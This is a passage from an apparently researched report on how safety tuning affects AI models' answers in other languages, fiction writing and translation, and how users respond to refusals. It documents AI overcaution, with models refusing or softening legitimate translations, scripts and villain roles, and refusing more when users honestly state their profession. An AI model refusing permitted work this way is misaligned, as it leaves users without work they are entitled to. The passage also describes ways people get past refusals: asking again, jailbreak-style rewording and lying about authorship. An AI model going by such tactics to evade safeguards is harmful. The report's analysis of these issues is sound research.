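| Thai | 48.9% | 40.9% | 38.6% | 45.0% |

Most figures are below 50%, so the judge usually preferred the safety-tuned model. One reason may be that removing the refusals damaged the copies. Gemma's copy scored about four points lower on general tests. The damage was similar in each language, so the differences between languages are more informative than the absolute figures.

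Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety consistently carries a larger penalty for people who don't use English, but their results vary by model. On average, the penalty in the other five languages was 19.3 points higher than in English for Gemma and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5. It differed by only 0.6 points for Llama, and was 10.3 points lower outside English for Qwen3.

The gaps for Gemma and Qwen2.5 persisted in several checks. They shrank to 13.3 and 8.0 points when Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length. On questions unrelated to safety, the gap fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5, so most of the gap arises on sensitive questions.

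The explanation for Qwen3 is less convincing. Yoon and colleagues say its penalty is smaller outside English because its safeguards often don't activate there. But they also found that Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful prompts in English and to between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other five languages, so its safeguards were clearly working in all six.

A smaller experiment by Yoon and colleagues offers a better clue. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, adding 20,000 English safety examples for one copy and 20,000 ordinary instructions in several languages for the other. The Safety Cost was 57.9% in English but 39.5% to 43.8% in four other languages, so safety training in English may affect English users most. The two sets of extra examples may also have differed in quality, which would affect the comparison.

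### More than refusals

Refusals explain nearly all of some differences between languages. On the hardest set of questions, Gemma refused 22% in English and 53% in Vietnamese, while its altered copy refused none. The Safety Cost rose by almost the same amount, from 24% in English to 54% in Vietnamese.

On a milder set, Gemma refused 1% of the questions in English and 6% in Korean, but the penalty rose from 7.5% in English to 33% in Korean. Even if the judge preferred the altered copy every time Gemma refused, the extra refusals would account for only about 5 points of that 25.5-point increase. On a third set, Gemma refused slightly less often in Korean than in English, and the penalty still rose by 17 points.

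When both versions answered, the judge mostly preferred the one with more practical detail or wider coverage. Accuracy and clear structure came next. The losses could be minor. In one example, a user asks how to test security cameras. The safety-tuned model lists 10 steps and the altered copy lists 14, including checks of linked alarms, and the judge slightly preferred the longer list. Counting refusals would miss such differences, though few users would notice them.

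The refusal counts also suggest that using Chinese doesn't avoid refusals in every model. On the hardest questions, Gemma refused 37% in Chinese and 22% in English, Qwen2.5 refused 25% and 12%, and Llama 3.3 refused 10% in both. Yoon and colleagues translated the same questions into each language, so this comparison is fairer than the one that led Im and colleagues to their detour. The detour worked with GPT-4o mini, but it might cause more refusals with Gemma.

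All of these results come from answering questions, not from translation. A model can leave useful advice out of an answer without anyone noticing, but the source text determines what a translation should contain. The closest equivalent in translation would be a missing sentence or a softened insult, and the Safety Cost doesn't measure either.

The refusal rates may be a better guide to translation. Llama 3.3 refused 33% of the hardest questions in French, more than three times its rate in English. In the Swiss court study, the same model refused translations into French about seven times as often as translations into German. Yoon and colleagues suggest that Llama's cost is low in Thai because Meta officially supports the language. But Meta also supports French, where Llama's average cost was 60.4%, its highest in any language they tested.

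## What does safety tuning do to fiction?

A content filter may flag a violent or sexual scene, or a model may write the scene but make it tamer or more preachy than the writer asked for. In late 2023, OpenAI's filter flagged 69% of a sample of real television scripts, although GPT-4 seems to have rarely refused to write a similar episode. In a 2025 test, chat models played selfish and villainous characters somewhat less convincingly than good ones. Safety tuning probably contributes to that gap, but so might training that rewards pleasant answers, or a lack of skill.

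Faithfulness in fiction means keeping to the writer's premise, characters and tone. A writer might ask for a story about a con man who cheats a widow out of her savings and gets away with it, told in his own cheerful voice. If he gives the money back, the model has changed the premise. If he lies awake feeling guilty, it has changed the character, and if he pauses to warn the reader about fraud, it has changed the tone.

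Changes that safety tuning makes to fiction are harder to prove than a softened insult in a translated novel, because there is no original to compare them with. A brief also leaves most of a story open. If it doesn't say what happens to a con man, an ending in which he repents isn't unfaithful, though it may be dull. Researchers can avoid this problem by using existing stories, such as broadcast television episodes and published novels.

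### Famous television shows and OpenAI's filter

During the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Haverford College and Penn State asked ChatGPT for scripts based on existing shows. It refused so often that they decided to study ChatGPT's content moderation instead. Their paper, *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024), covers the first seasons of 100 popular shows, or 1,392 episodes. They collected up to three synopses of each episode, ranging from a single sentence to a scene-by-scene account, and replaced the characters' names. GPT-3.5 wrote two scripts from each synopsis and GPT-4 wrote one, 9,927 in total. The researchers also found 81 real scripts from the same shows.

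They then ran every script through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a content filter for programmers. Because the filter sometimes gave different results for the same text, they checked each generated script 20 times and each real one 60 times. The filter flagged 69.1% of the real scripts, 18.6% of GPT-3.5's and 17.2% of GPT-4's. It flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, which warns only that a show may not suit younger children, and 71% of those rated TV-14, though OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from the age of 13.

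The gap between real and generated scripts is weak evidence that the models write tamer stories. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while the generated ones averaged about 576 in a pilot. If every 576-word stretch had an independent 18% chance of a flag, a real script would have about 20 chances, and the probability of at least one flag would be

$$1 - 0.82^{20} \approx 0.98$$

Violence isn't spread so evenly, and the filter may treat long texts differently. But length could easily account for the whole gap.

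The detailed synopses provide better evidence. GPT-4's scripts based on them drew fewer flags than the synopses did, so the model may have dropped or toned down some of the violence. The scripts' length may also explain the difference, since a few hundred words can't cover every scene in an episode. Generated scripts also scored low for sexual content, even in romances, while real scripts scored high. Mahomed and colleagues suspect OpenAI tuned its models to avoid sexual content.

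The researchers compared genres with a linear regression, which estimates how much each genre changes the chance of a flag when the other genres and age rating are held constant. The table shows the main results for GPT-3.5's scripts.

| Genre | Change in the chance of a flag (percentage points) | Shows |
|---|---|---|
| Drama | +25.7 | 86 |
| Animation | +24.8 | 3 |
| Science fiction | +23.0 | 27 |
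| Horror | +22.3 | 11 |
| Crime | +17.4 | 36 |
| Fantasy | +11.9 | 17 |
| Thriller | +9.0 | 48 |
| Romance | −0.1 | 19 |
| Mystery | −8.3 | 39 |

Most shows belong to several genres, so the effects of genre add up. An episode of a show classed as both crime and drama is about 43 percentage points more likely to be flagged than an episode in neither genre. Each step up in age rating adds only about 4 points. These estimates are less certain than they look because episodes of the same show resemble one another. This problem is worst for animation, which includes only three shows. Their episodes were flagged mostly for harassment, as might be expected with *South Park* among them.

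Across all genres, violence was the most common reason for a flag. OpenAI's violence category covered any text that depicts death, violence or injury, so a fight scene qualified however the story treated it. The hate category was narrower, covering text that expresses, incites or promotes hatred. The five shows with the most flagged scripts were *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*, all full of fights. The filter was mostly right about what these scripts contained, but that doesn't show that it made sense to warn adult writers about superhero fights.

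### What a flag meant for the writer

In Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024), Sorelle Friedler, one of the researchers, says that 69% of the real scripts "wouldn't make it through the content filters". The audit doesn't support a claim that strong. When ChatGPT's filter flagged a text in late 2023, the user might see an orange warning with the text still readable, or a red notice in place of the text. The moderation endpoint gave programmers a score and a yes or no for each category, but it had no equivalent of the orange warning, so the audit couldn't separate scripts that ChatGPT would have hidden from those it would have shown with a warning.

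Flags also varied between attempts. When GPT-3.5 wrote two scripts from the same synopsis, either both were flagged or neither was 88.3% of the time, compared with about 70% expected by chance. For the remaining synopses, roughly one in eight, only one script was flagged, so a writer who hit a warning might have avoided it by asking again.

The model's own refusals were much rarer than flags. Mahomed and colleagues searched GPT-4's 3,309 responses for "copyright", "cannot fulfill" and "can't fulfill", and found 43 with at least one match. In 34 of them, GPT-4 had written a script anyway. For example, after declining an episode of *Sex Education* as possibly explicit, it wrote a full script called "Undercover High". The other nine responses, about 0.3% of the total, contained no script, and in at least two of them GPT-4 cited the length of the task. GPT-3.5 had no matches.

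The true number of refusals could be higher, because the search would miss refusals worded differently, such as GPT-4's usual "Sorry, but I can't assist with that". The researchers' early trouble with ChatGPT suggests that the ordinary app was stricter than the version for programmers.

Content warnings can frustrate writers even when they don't hide any text. In *Violation of content usage guidelines*, a 2024 post on OpenAI's forum, a novelist complains that ChatGPT attached warnings to any injury or death in a space western, including an ordinary bar shootout. The novelist, who was working on stories for adults, concluded that the product was meant for failed authors of children's books.

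Within weeks, OpenAI replaced the version of the filter used in the audit, and Mahomed and colleagues' first tests of the new one showed major changes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) later reported that OpenAI's filter flagged 2.4% of the material tested between July and September 2025. That material was about social and political issues, so the lower rate doesn't show that the filter has become more tolerant of fiction.

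### OpenAI's changing rules on mature fiction

The first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, came out in May 2024 and included a rule against "not safe for work" content (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*). According to Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*, this meant anything unsuitable for a professional conversation, which could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. A single chapter of a war novel could contain most of these.

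In February 2025 OpenAI replaced this with a rule that still barred erotica, extreme gore and depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, but made an exception for creative, historical and other contexts where such material is appropriate. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* classes this material as "sensitive", a milder category than prohibited or restricted content. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company promised users the freedom to "explore, debate, and create" without arbitrary restrictions.

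The exception is easy to miss. In *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, a forum thread from the day of the change, the first person to reply thought the new rule was a complete ban until someone else pointed out the exception in its second half. The exception also leaves a lot to judgement, because people can present a request for pornography as a request for a story.

Later versions explained how context can override a default. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets a mild preference against swearing, which a user can override just by asking for a realistic pirate. By the same logic, a user who asks for a gritty prison novel should get characters who talk like prisoners. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its models didn't yet fully follow the Spec.

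In the same month, chief executive Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" that would let verified adults generate erotica. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* had reported on the idea in February. Some users expected it by December. One of them complained on OpenAI's forum that ChatGPT had ruled out ever allowing explicit content, despite Altman's announcement. (A chatbot is a poor source on its maker's plans.)

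OpenAI delayed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode and then put it on indefinite hold, as Thubron reported in March 2026 in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. OpenAI's own advisers on wellbeing had unanimously objected in January, according to *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would gain access to adult mode. At one point the company's age-estimation system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, which could have let in around 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18.

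The advisers worried mainly about erotic conversations with the chatbot, and their objections apply less well to a sex scene in a novel. But the two can be hard to tell apart, because a user who plays one lover and asks the model to play the other is both writing interactive fiction and having an erotic conversation. A company that can't reliably recognise children has a reasonable case for caution, even if that makes the model less useful to some novelists.

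As of September 2026, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). An August edition of the Spec clarified how models should deal with teenagers (Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). On October 29, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation (OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger thezvi compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in practice, with the same absolute prohibitions. The exception for creative work therefore probably survives.

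In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI writes that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. In fiction, an example would be giving a con man a conscience because readers ought to have one. However, OpenAI said in October that its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, repeat the promise of freedom to create.

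A novelist using ChatGPT in late 2026 can expect the written rules to allow murder, cruelty and foul language where the story needs them. It is much less certain that the rules allow explicit sex, and the model may be more cautious than the rules require.

### What writers complained about in 2023

When a model does write the story, experienced writers may still dislike the result. For *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models*, Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 emerging writers with formal training, such as a master's degree in creative writing, to produce 30 stories with GPT-3.5. Each writer chose a genre and supplied a plot, and the model wrote a first draft of about 1,500 words. The writers could then edit the draft themselves, ask the model to rewrite passages, or ask it for criticism.

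The study's participants found GPT-3.5 more useful for rewriting and feedback than for original ideas. They complained that its endings were predictable and overly moralistic, that it couldn't write about darker subjects, and that its writing was clichéd, repetitive and lacking in subtext. Before the study began, the researchers had noticed that the drafts explained a great deal and contained hardly any dialogue, so they added a button for inserting some.

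GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and the complaints come from comments, so we can't use them to estimate how many stories ended with a lesson. Safety tuning seems to explain the refusals to write about dark subjects, but not the clichés and missing dialogue, which would spoil a story about a harmless subject just as badly. It may or may not explain the moralising.

### Villains who can't scheme

In *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), Yi, Jiang and colleagues at Tencent and Sun Yat-sen University measured how well models play bad people. They started with a large collection of scenes and characters from fiction and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the characters into four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king in *Game of Thrones*. The test used 800 characters, 200 from each level. Each model received a character's profile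 and a scene, and had to continue the scene as an expert actor playing that character.

AI raters then listed everything that didn't fit the character and gave each inconsistency a severity from 1 to 5. The score for a character was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

D is the total severity of the inconsistencies, D_m is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances for mistakes in a longer part. A character with one inconsistency of severity 4 who speaks five times scores 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.75, or 3.35.

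| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The 0.59 gap between paragons and villains is about the size of the penalty for one extra inconsistency of severity 1. It is also about the size of the bonus for four extra lines of dialogue, so part of the gap could come from the scoring formula if villains tended to speak less. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt. Letting models reason before answering made almost no difference. Villains scored 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without.

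Yi and colleagues blame safety tuning, arguing that models trained to be honest and helpful struggle to play people who are neither. They note that the largest drop comes with the egoists, whose selfishness is the opposite of helpfulness. They also found that the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, did worse with villains than their high rank as general chatbots would suggest.

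However, they didn't measure how strict each model's safety tuning was, and the differences between models fit their explanation poorly. The table gives each model's villain score and how much lower it scored on egoists than on flawed but good characters.

| Model | Villain score | Drop from flawed but good to egoist |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (with reasoning) | 2.82 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.75 | 0.30 |
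| o3 | 2.70 | 0.42 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2.65 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.56 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 2.54 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.48 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.33 | 0.65 |

Grok is known for its looser safeguards, so if strict safety tuning were the main reason models play villains poorly, Grok 4 should have done much better than the Claude models. It did about as badly and had a larger drop. Qwen3-Max came last of all 18 entries in the full ranking, although a smaller Qwen3 model had translated the Swiss court's most disturbing passages without refusing. GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, played villains best, with a score of 2.96.

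The scores for individual traits are also mixed. Yi and colleagues calculated the average penalty for characters with each trait, and a higher penalty means a worse performance.

| Trait | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 3.43 | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.74 |
| Ambitious | 3.31 | 3.03 | 3.33 | 3.51 |
| Manipulative | none | 3.06 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Cruel | none | none | 3.46 | 3.33 |

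Loyal villains drew a higher penalty than loyal heroes, and ambitious villains a higher one than ambitious heroes, so the character's morality does seem to matter. But cruel villains had a lower penalty than loyal villains, and even than loyal paragons. If models avoided the behaviour that safety tuning discourages, cruel villains should have been among the hardest to play. A loyal villain may be difficult because the part combines conflicting traits, which would be a problem of skill. Some of these groups are small, with only 23 loyal villains and six manipulative characters in the flawed but good group.

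In one test scene, Maeve, a scheming fairy queen, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid demon king. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, with smiles and veiled provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 had Maeve call Erawan an "arrogant fool". He then flew into a rage, shoved her and threatened to send her back in pieces. Yi and colleagues think that safety training may discourage deceit more than open aggression.

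That is possible, but one might expect a safety-tuned model to write fewer threats, and Claude's version had more than the scene called for. A shouting match is also easier to write than a battle of wits, in which the writer has to keep track of what each character knows, wants and hides, and let the reader see through lines that fool the other character. Weak human writers have the same trouble, so it can arise without safety tuning.

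The scoring adds some uncertainty. AI models judged the performances, and the Swiss court study found that such judges disagreed badly about softened wording. If the judges have the same idea of villainy as the models being tested, they might also overlook a shared fault. Gemini assigned the moral levels and was also one of the models being tested.

### A model trained on novels

Another approach is to train a model to write books instead of answering questions. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, argue that fiction depends on deception, moral ambiguity and unreliable narrators, all of which assistants learn to avoid. They say ordinary chat models over-explain their characters' motives, settle conflicts too directly and fall back on safe, predictable behaviour. Writers made very similar complaints about GPT-3.5 three years earlier.

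All four researchers work for Pageshift Entertainment, a company that makes writing models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that general assistants write poor fiction. They have released the model and its training data, so others can check their work.

The training data came from about 6,000 public-domain books. For each book, a language model divided the chapters into scenes and rated every scene from 0 to 100 for qualities such as action, dialogue and erotic content. It then summarised the scenes, combined the summaries into chapter outlines and a plan for the whole book, and invented a request that the book might answer. Training ran in the opposite direction. Given the invented request, the new model learned to produce the plan and then the novelist's own text:

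$$p(\text{plan}, \text{book} \mid \text{request}) = p(\text{plan} \mid \text{request}) \times p(\text{book} \mid \text{request}, \text{plan})$$

The training raises both probabilities on the right. A chat model tuned on human ratings learns to write what raters prefer, but this model learns to write what a novelist wrote. If a narrator in its training data lies to the reader for 300 pages, it is rewarded for writing a narrator who lies in the same way.

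The resulting model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the researchers' evaluation of writing quality. This shows that specialised training can produce better fiction than a much more general assistant, but not that safety tuning made the assistants' fiction worse. The new model was also trained on thousands of novels and had a method for planning at length, and either could explain the improvement. A fairer test of the researchers' argument would train a second copy in the same way on books with honest narrators and kind characters, then compare how the two write a liar.

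A model that faithfully imitates old novels might still moralise, but like a Victorian narrator instead of a chatbot. Most books in the public domain are about a century old or more, and many Victorian narrators interrupted the story to give the reader a moral lesson. They were also shy about sex.

### Safety rules, pleasant habits or lack of skill

Safety rules, raters' tastes and lack of skill can all produce the same flat villain, but they should affect other stories differently. If safety rules are the cause, a story about a kidnapping should turn out worse than one about a lost dog, which should come out well. If raters' tastes are the cause, the story about the lost dog will probably end with a lesson about friendship. Lack of skill should weaken any scene that depends on what a character is hiding, even if the secret is innocent, and should matter less as models improve.

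Raters' tastes could have a large effect even if they are mild. Someone who compares two stories may slightly prefer the one with the reassuring ending, without realising that the model will learn to reassure everybody. Suppose that a share p of a model's stories end with a moral before this training, and that such endings get a reward that is higher by Δr. Developers often add a penalty, with strength β, for drifting too far from the original model. In theory, if training finds the best balance between the reward and the penalty, the new share q satisfies

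$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{\Delta r / \beta}$$

As an invented example, if 30% of stories end with a moral before tuning, Δr is 0.3 and β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of a moral by about 20 and raises the share to 90%. Each ending might be fine by itself, but a novelist who gets a moral in nine of ten drafts will call the model preachy, as the writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study did, even though no safety rule was involved.

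Safety ratings can work through the same formula, if raters reward stories that condemn their criminals. To test for this, a researcher could ask for pairs of stories that need the same skill but differ in morality. In one story a husband hides an affair from his wife, and in the other he hides her surprise party. Both stories need the husband to lie convincingly while the reader can tell he is lying. If the model makes both husbands confess, it probably can't write concealment. If only the unfaithful husband confesses, the model is responding to the affair.

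Yi and colleagues' scores allow a rough version of this comparison. Manipulative characters who were basically good had a penalty of 3.06, while manipulative villains had one of 3.39. This suggests that a character's morality affects the penalty, but only six of the manipulative characters were basically good, and their scenes may have been easier in other ways.

A researcher could test the effect of refusal training by giving the 800 characters to the ordinary Llama 3.3 and to one of the altered copies that no longer refuse, whose makers changed little else. If the altered copy wrote better villains but not better paragons, refusal training would be part of the problem. If neither changed, the likelier causes would be raters' tastes and lack of skill, although the altered copy might keep some milder habits from its safety tuning. Comparing a chat model with its base version, from before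 any of this tuning, would be less useful because several causes would change at once. The base model lacks both the safety tuning and the influence of raters' tastes, and it is also worse at following a brief.

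## What do users do when a model refuses, and does it work?

When a model refuses to translate something, some users ask again or explain why they need it. Others ask for a literal translation or switch to another model. Asking again works fairly often, because refusals are partly random. Explaining can backfire, since a model can't check whether the explanation is true. Instructions to keep the swearing made one small model more faithful and another more likely to refuse. Switching models is probably the most dependable remedy, but it only helps users who notice that something is missing.

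These methods overlap with jailbreak-style prompting, which means wording a request to avoid triggering a model's safety behaviour. Both criminals and people who only want to translate a novel do this.

### Reports from user forums

In *Chat GPT for translation has somehow become even worse*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a GPT-4o user complains of having to ask two or three times to get even a three-word sentence translated. The user eventually succeeded by inventing a reason for needing the translation. Another user guessed that copyright was the problem, and recommended lying about the purpose and claiming to have written the text. The first user replied that the text, a German book, really was their own work. They had given up on ChatGPT and moved to Claude, which translated it.

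*Completely absurd "Prohibited Content" blocks on literal fiction translations* describes how Google's filter blocked a Gemini user's Ukrainian translation of a published Chinese fantasy novel 20 times in a row, which used up the user's quota. The chapter features a fire spirit that can look like a small girl or an alluring woman, and the user complained that the filter reacted to the words without taking the story into account. A second user reported similar blocks on Japanese novels, including a scene in which two children huddle under a blanket. Gemini used to stop partway through, so this user could ask it to continue. Later it returned nothing, and the user could no longer tell which passage had caused the problem.

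In another OpenAI thread, *ChatGPT*, a user asked for a Korean translation to send to their mother. ChatGPT replied in Korean that it couldn't translate the text, and the user, who couldn't read Korean, took the reply for the translation. Other users advised translating such output back with a different program. This would have exposed the refusal, but it is less reliable for detecting a softened translation, because the second program may tone down the text too.

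These reports show that the problems happen, but not how often, since people rarely post about a translation that went smoothly. They also leave out important details. The fantasy novel's translator insists that the chapter has no sexual content, but the post doesn't include the chapter, and there is some reason for a filter that protects children to flag a character who is both childlike and alluring.

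Failing to reproduce a refusal is also weak evidence that the model won't refuse again. In *Why Does Gemini Misinterpret Neutral Texts as Negative?*, Muhammad_Wildan_Habi reported that Gemini wouldn't translate a Persian aphorism about cowards who rot and brave people who burn. Google's support staff tried it in two places, had no trouble, and suggested trying again. If Gemini refused the aphorism one time in ten, two attempts in a row would still both succeed 81% of the time.

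### What people do after a refusal

Chat logs are a less selective source of evidence. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied English conversations with 15 models from 2023 to 2025, focusing on prompts that a moderation classifier rated as at least slightly risky. In the main analysis, the model refused in its first reply in about 22,000 conversations. Users sent another message in only about 3,000 of these (14%).

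Of those messages that weren't blank, 58% repeated or reworded the request. Another 20% used jailbreak-style tactics such as role play or threats, compared with 6.5% when the model had answered the first message. Some of these users may have wanted something harmful, and the logs cover all kinds of requests, so we can't infer from these figures how translators behave.

Many people leave after one reply even when they get what they wanted, so Kireyev isolated the effect of refusals by comparing nearly identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the 13 groups of conversations, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. Leaving a conversation isn't always giving up, though. In the largest group, some users pasted the same prompt into a new chat, and 93% of conversations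 came from internet addresses that appeared more than once.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives two examples of how undergraduates reacted when ChatGPT said it couldn't do something, for reasons unrelated to safety. One student reworded a question about a job interview and got a useful answer after two extra turns. Another, who wanted help comparing two pages of a colouring book, called ChatGPT a "dumbass" and left.

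### Asking again

Kireyev's logs include ten identical requests to GPT-4 Turbo for an episode of a series based on Disney's *Encanto*, in which one cousin hypnotises another into behaving like a dog. The model refused nine times and wrote the episode once.

The Swiss court study allows an estimate for translation and summary. Of the prompt-model combinations that Wuhrmann and colleagues ran three times each, 8.2% went wrong once, 4.7% twice and 6.0% every time, counting both refusals and disclaimers. Every bad response can be compared with the two other runs of the same prompt. A prompt with one bad run gives two comparisons, both with a clean response. A prompt with two bad runs gives four comparisons, two of them clean, and a prompt with three gives six, none of them clean. The chance that an identical second attempt succeeds is therefore

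$$\frac{2(8.2) + 2(4.7)}{2(8.2) + 4(4.7) + 6(6.0)} \approx 0.36$$

By the same method, a third attempt after two failures succeeds only about 21% of the time, because prompts that fail twice tend to be those the model nearly always refuses. The 20 blocks on the fantasy novel look like such a case. If they were all attempts at the same passage, and each had even a 20% chance of success, all 20 would fail only about 1% of the time.

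A success rate of 36% makes many accounts of clever prompting hard to interpret. Someone who invents a reason for their request after a refusal and then gets a translation will naturally credit the reason, but repeating the original request might have worked just as well.

Asking again also helps people who want something dangerous. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, with different amounts of randomness. The models switched between refusing, partly complying and complying on 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Decisions on copyright requests were by far the least stable. For 89% of these requests, the most common decision appeared in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs. A book translator whose model refuses on copyright grounds may therefore have a better than usual chance on a second attempt, although Larsen didn't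 test translation.

### Stating a profession or purpose

Prompting guides often advise users to tell the model who they are. When Kucherenko and colleagues tried this with small models, Llama 3.1 refused twice as often on real rulings when told that the user worked for a national supreme court. The table shows how the same statement affected responses to harmless questions that sound dangerous, averaged over five topics including violence and sex.

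| Model | French, no statement | French, with statement | German, no statement | German, with statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 46.4% | 16.4% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4% | 12.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.6% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The questions were the same with and without the statement, and the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so chance can't explain increases this large. An explicit jailbreak sharply increased refusals in some models and barely changed them in others.

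Larger models may react in a similar way. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests made to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, drawn from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the student's authorised role and 11.6% of the rest. They refused 50% of requests that both mentioned the role and used a word like "exploit" or "payload".

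This evidence is weaker than it looks, because students may have mentioned their role mainly when asking for something sensitive. The published percentages also imply that only about ten requests had both a stated role and a suspicious word, so the 50% is probably about five refusals.

Campbell and colleagues tried removing the statements by rewording the refused requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. About 37% of the refused requests therefore succeeded on the second attempt, almost exactly what we would expect from the Swiss figures if the requests had been repeated unchanged. The models and tasks were different, so the match may be a coincidence. But the researchers didn't also resubmit a group of requests word for word, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing the statements.

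A stated role doesn't always backfire, since a one-sentence system prompt about the court halved Llama 3.3's refusals in the Swiss study.

### Why an honest explanation may not help

The German book's author and someone who pirated it could both claim to have written it. A model that has only the text of the conversation can't tell which of them is lying. More detail doesn't solve this, because a liar can invent details too.

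A claim can still be evidence, depending on who tends to make it. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a request is harmful once the user has made a claim:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. In eight of those 10, the user claims to be a professional, having heard that it works. Only 50 of the 990 harmless requests include such a claim, because most people don't think they need to justify a translation. A claim then raises the chance that a request is harmful from 1% to 8 in 58, or about 14%. The claim would therefore be a warning sign, but refusing every request that includes one would block 50 harmless requests along with the eight harmful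 ones.

Training could make this worse. Developers test their models with many deceptive prompts, and if false claims are much more common in training than in real use, a model will learn to distrust users' claims too much. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate statements of authority with jailbreaks. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that justifying a request signals that it is sensitive. Neither study tested these explanations. Under either one, honest users who explain themselves would get worse service than those who don't.

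Developers can't instruct models to believe every user, because some people use translation requests to hide harmful aims. If lying about authorship became standard advice on forums, a true claim of authorship would be even weaker evidence than it is now.

### Asking for the swearing to stay in

A user can also describe the translation they want without giving a reason. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, tested this on social media and forum posts in English and French. They turned the instructions that human translators had followed for four collections of posts into four sets of 12 guidelines on matters such as spelling, emojis and hashtags. Every set included an instruction to translate open swearing without censoring it.

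Llama 3.1 8B refused at most 3% of the posts without the guidelines. With them, it refused up to 8% in two of the collections, PFSMB and MMTC, and no more than 4% in the other two, which had tamer content. Nishimwe and colleagues think the instruction to keep profanity is the likely cause, which makes sense because it implies that the posts may contain offensive material. But they added all 12 guidelines at once and never tested the one on profanity alone, so some of the increase could come from the longer, more complicated prompt.

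Gemma 2 9B followed the guidelines better. By default, it softened swear words. In one French post, someone complains of a *réveil casse couille*, which the human translator rendered as "a pain in the ass of a wake-up". Gemma first wrote "a rough awakening". With the guidelines, it wrote "a shitty wake-up", which is much closer in tone.

Gemma did less well at keeping the swearing in a tweet warning people not to "fuck with Merica." By default, it translated the warning into German as a request not to disturb America. When given guidelines on profanity, it used the German verb for having sex, which restored the obscenity but not the meaning. The human translator used an ordinary German idiom for picking a fight, with no swear word. Nishimwe and colleagues also found that the guidelines sometimes led Gemma to invent swear words. A user who demands a literal or uncensored translation can therefore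 get one that is cruder than the source text, and may mistake the crudeness for accuracy.

Narrower instructions may reduce refusals in some tasks. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models judging whether a text was offensive tended to refuse more when the prompt gave them more freedom in how to respond. Translation prompts already specify a particular kind of output, so narrowing them further may reduce refusals less.

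### Showing the model what a good translation looks like

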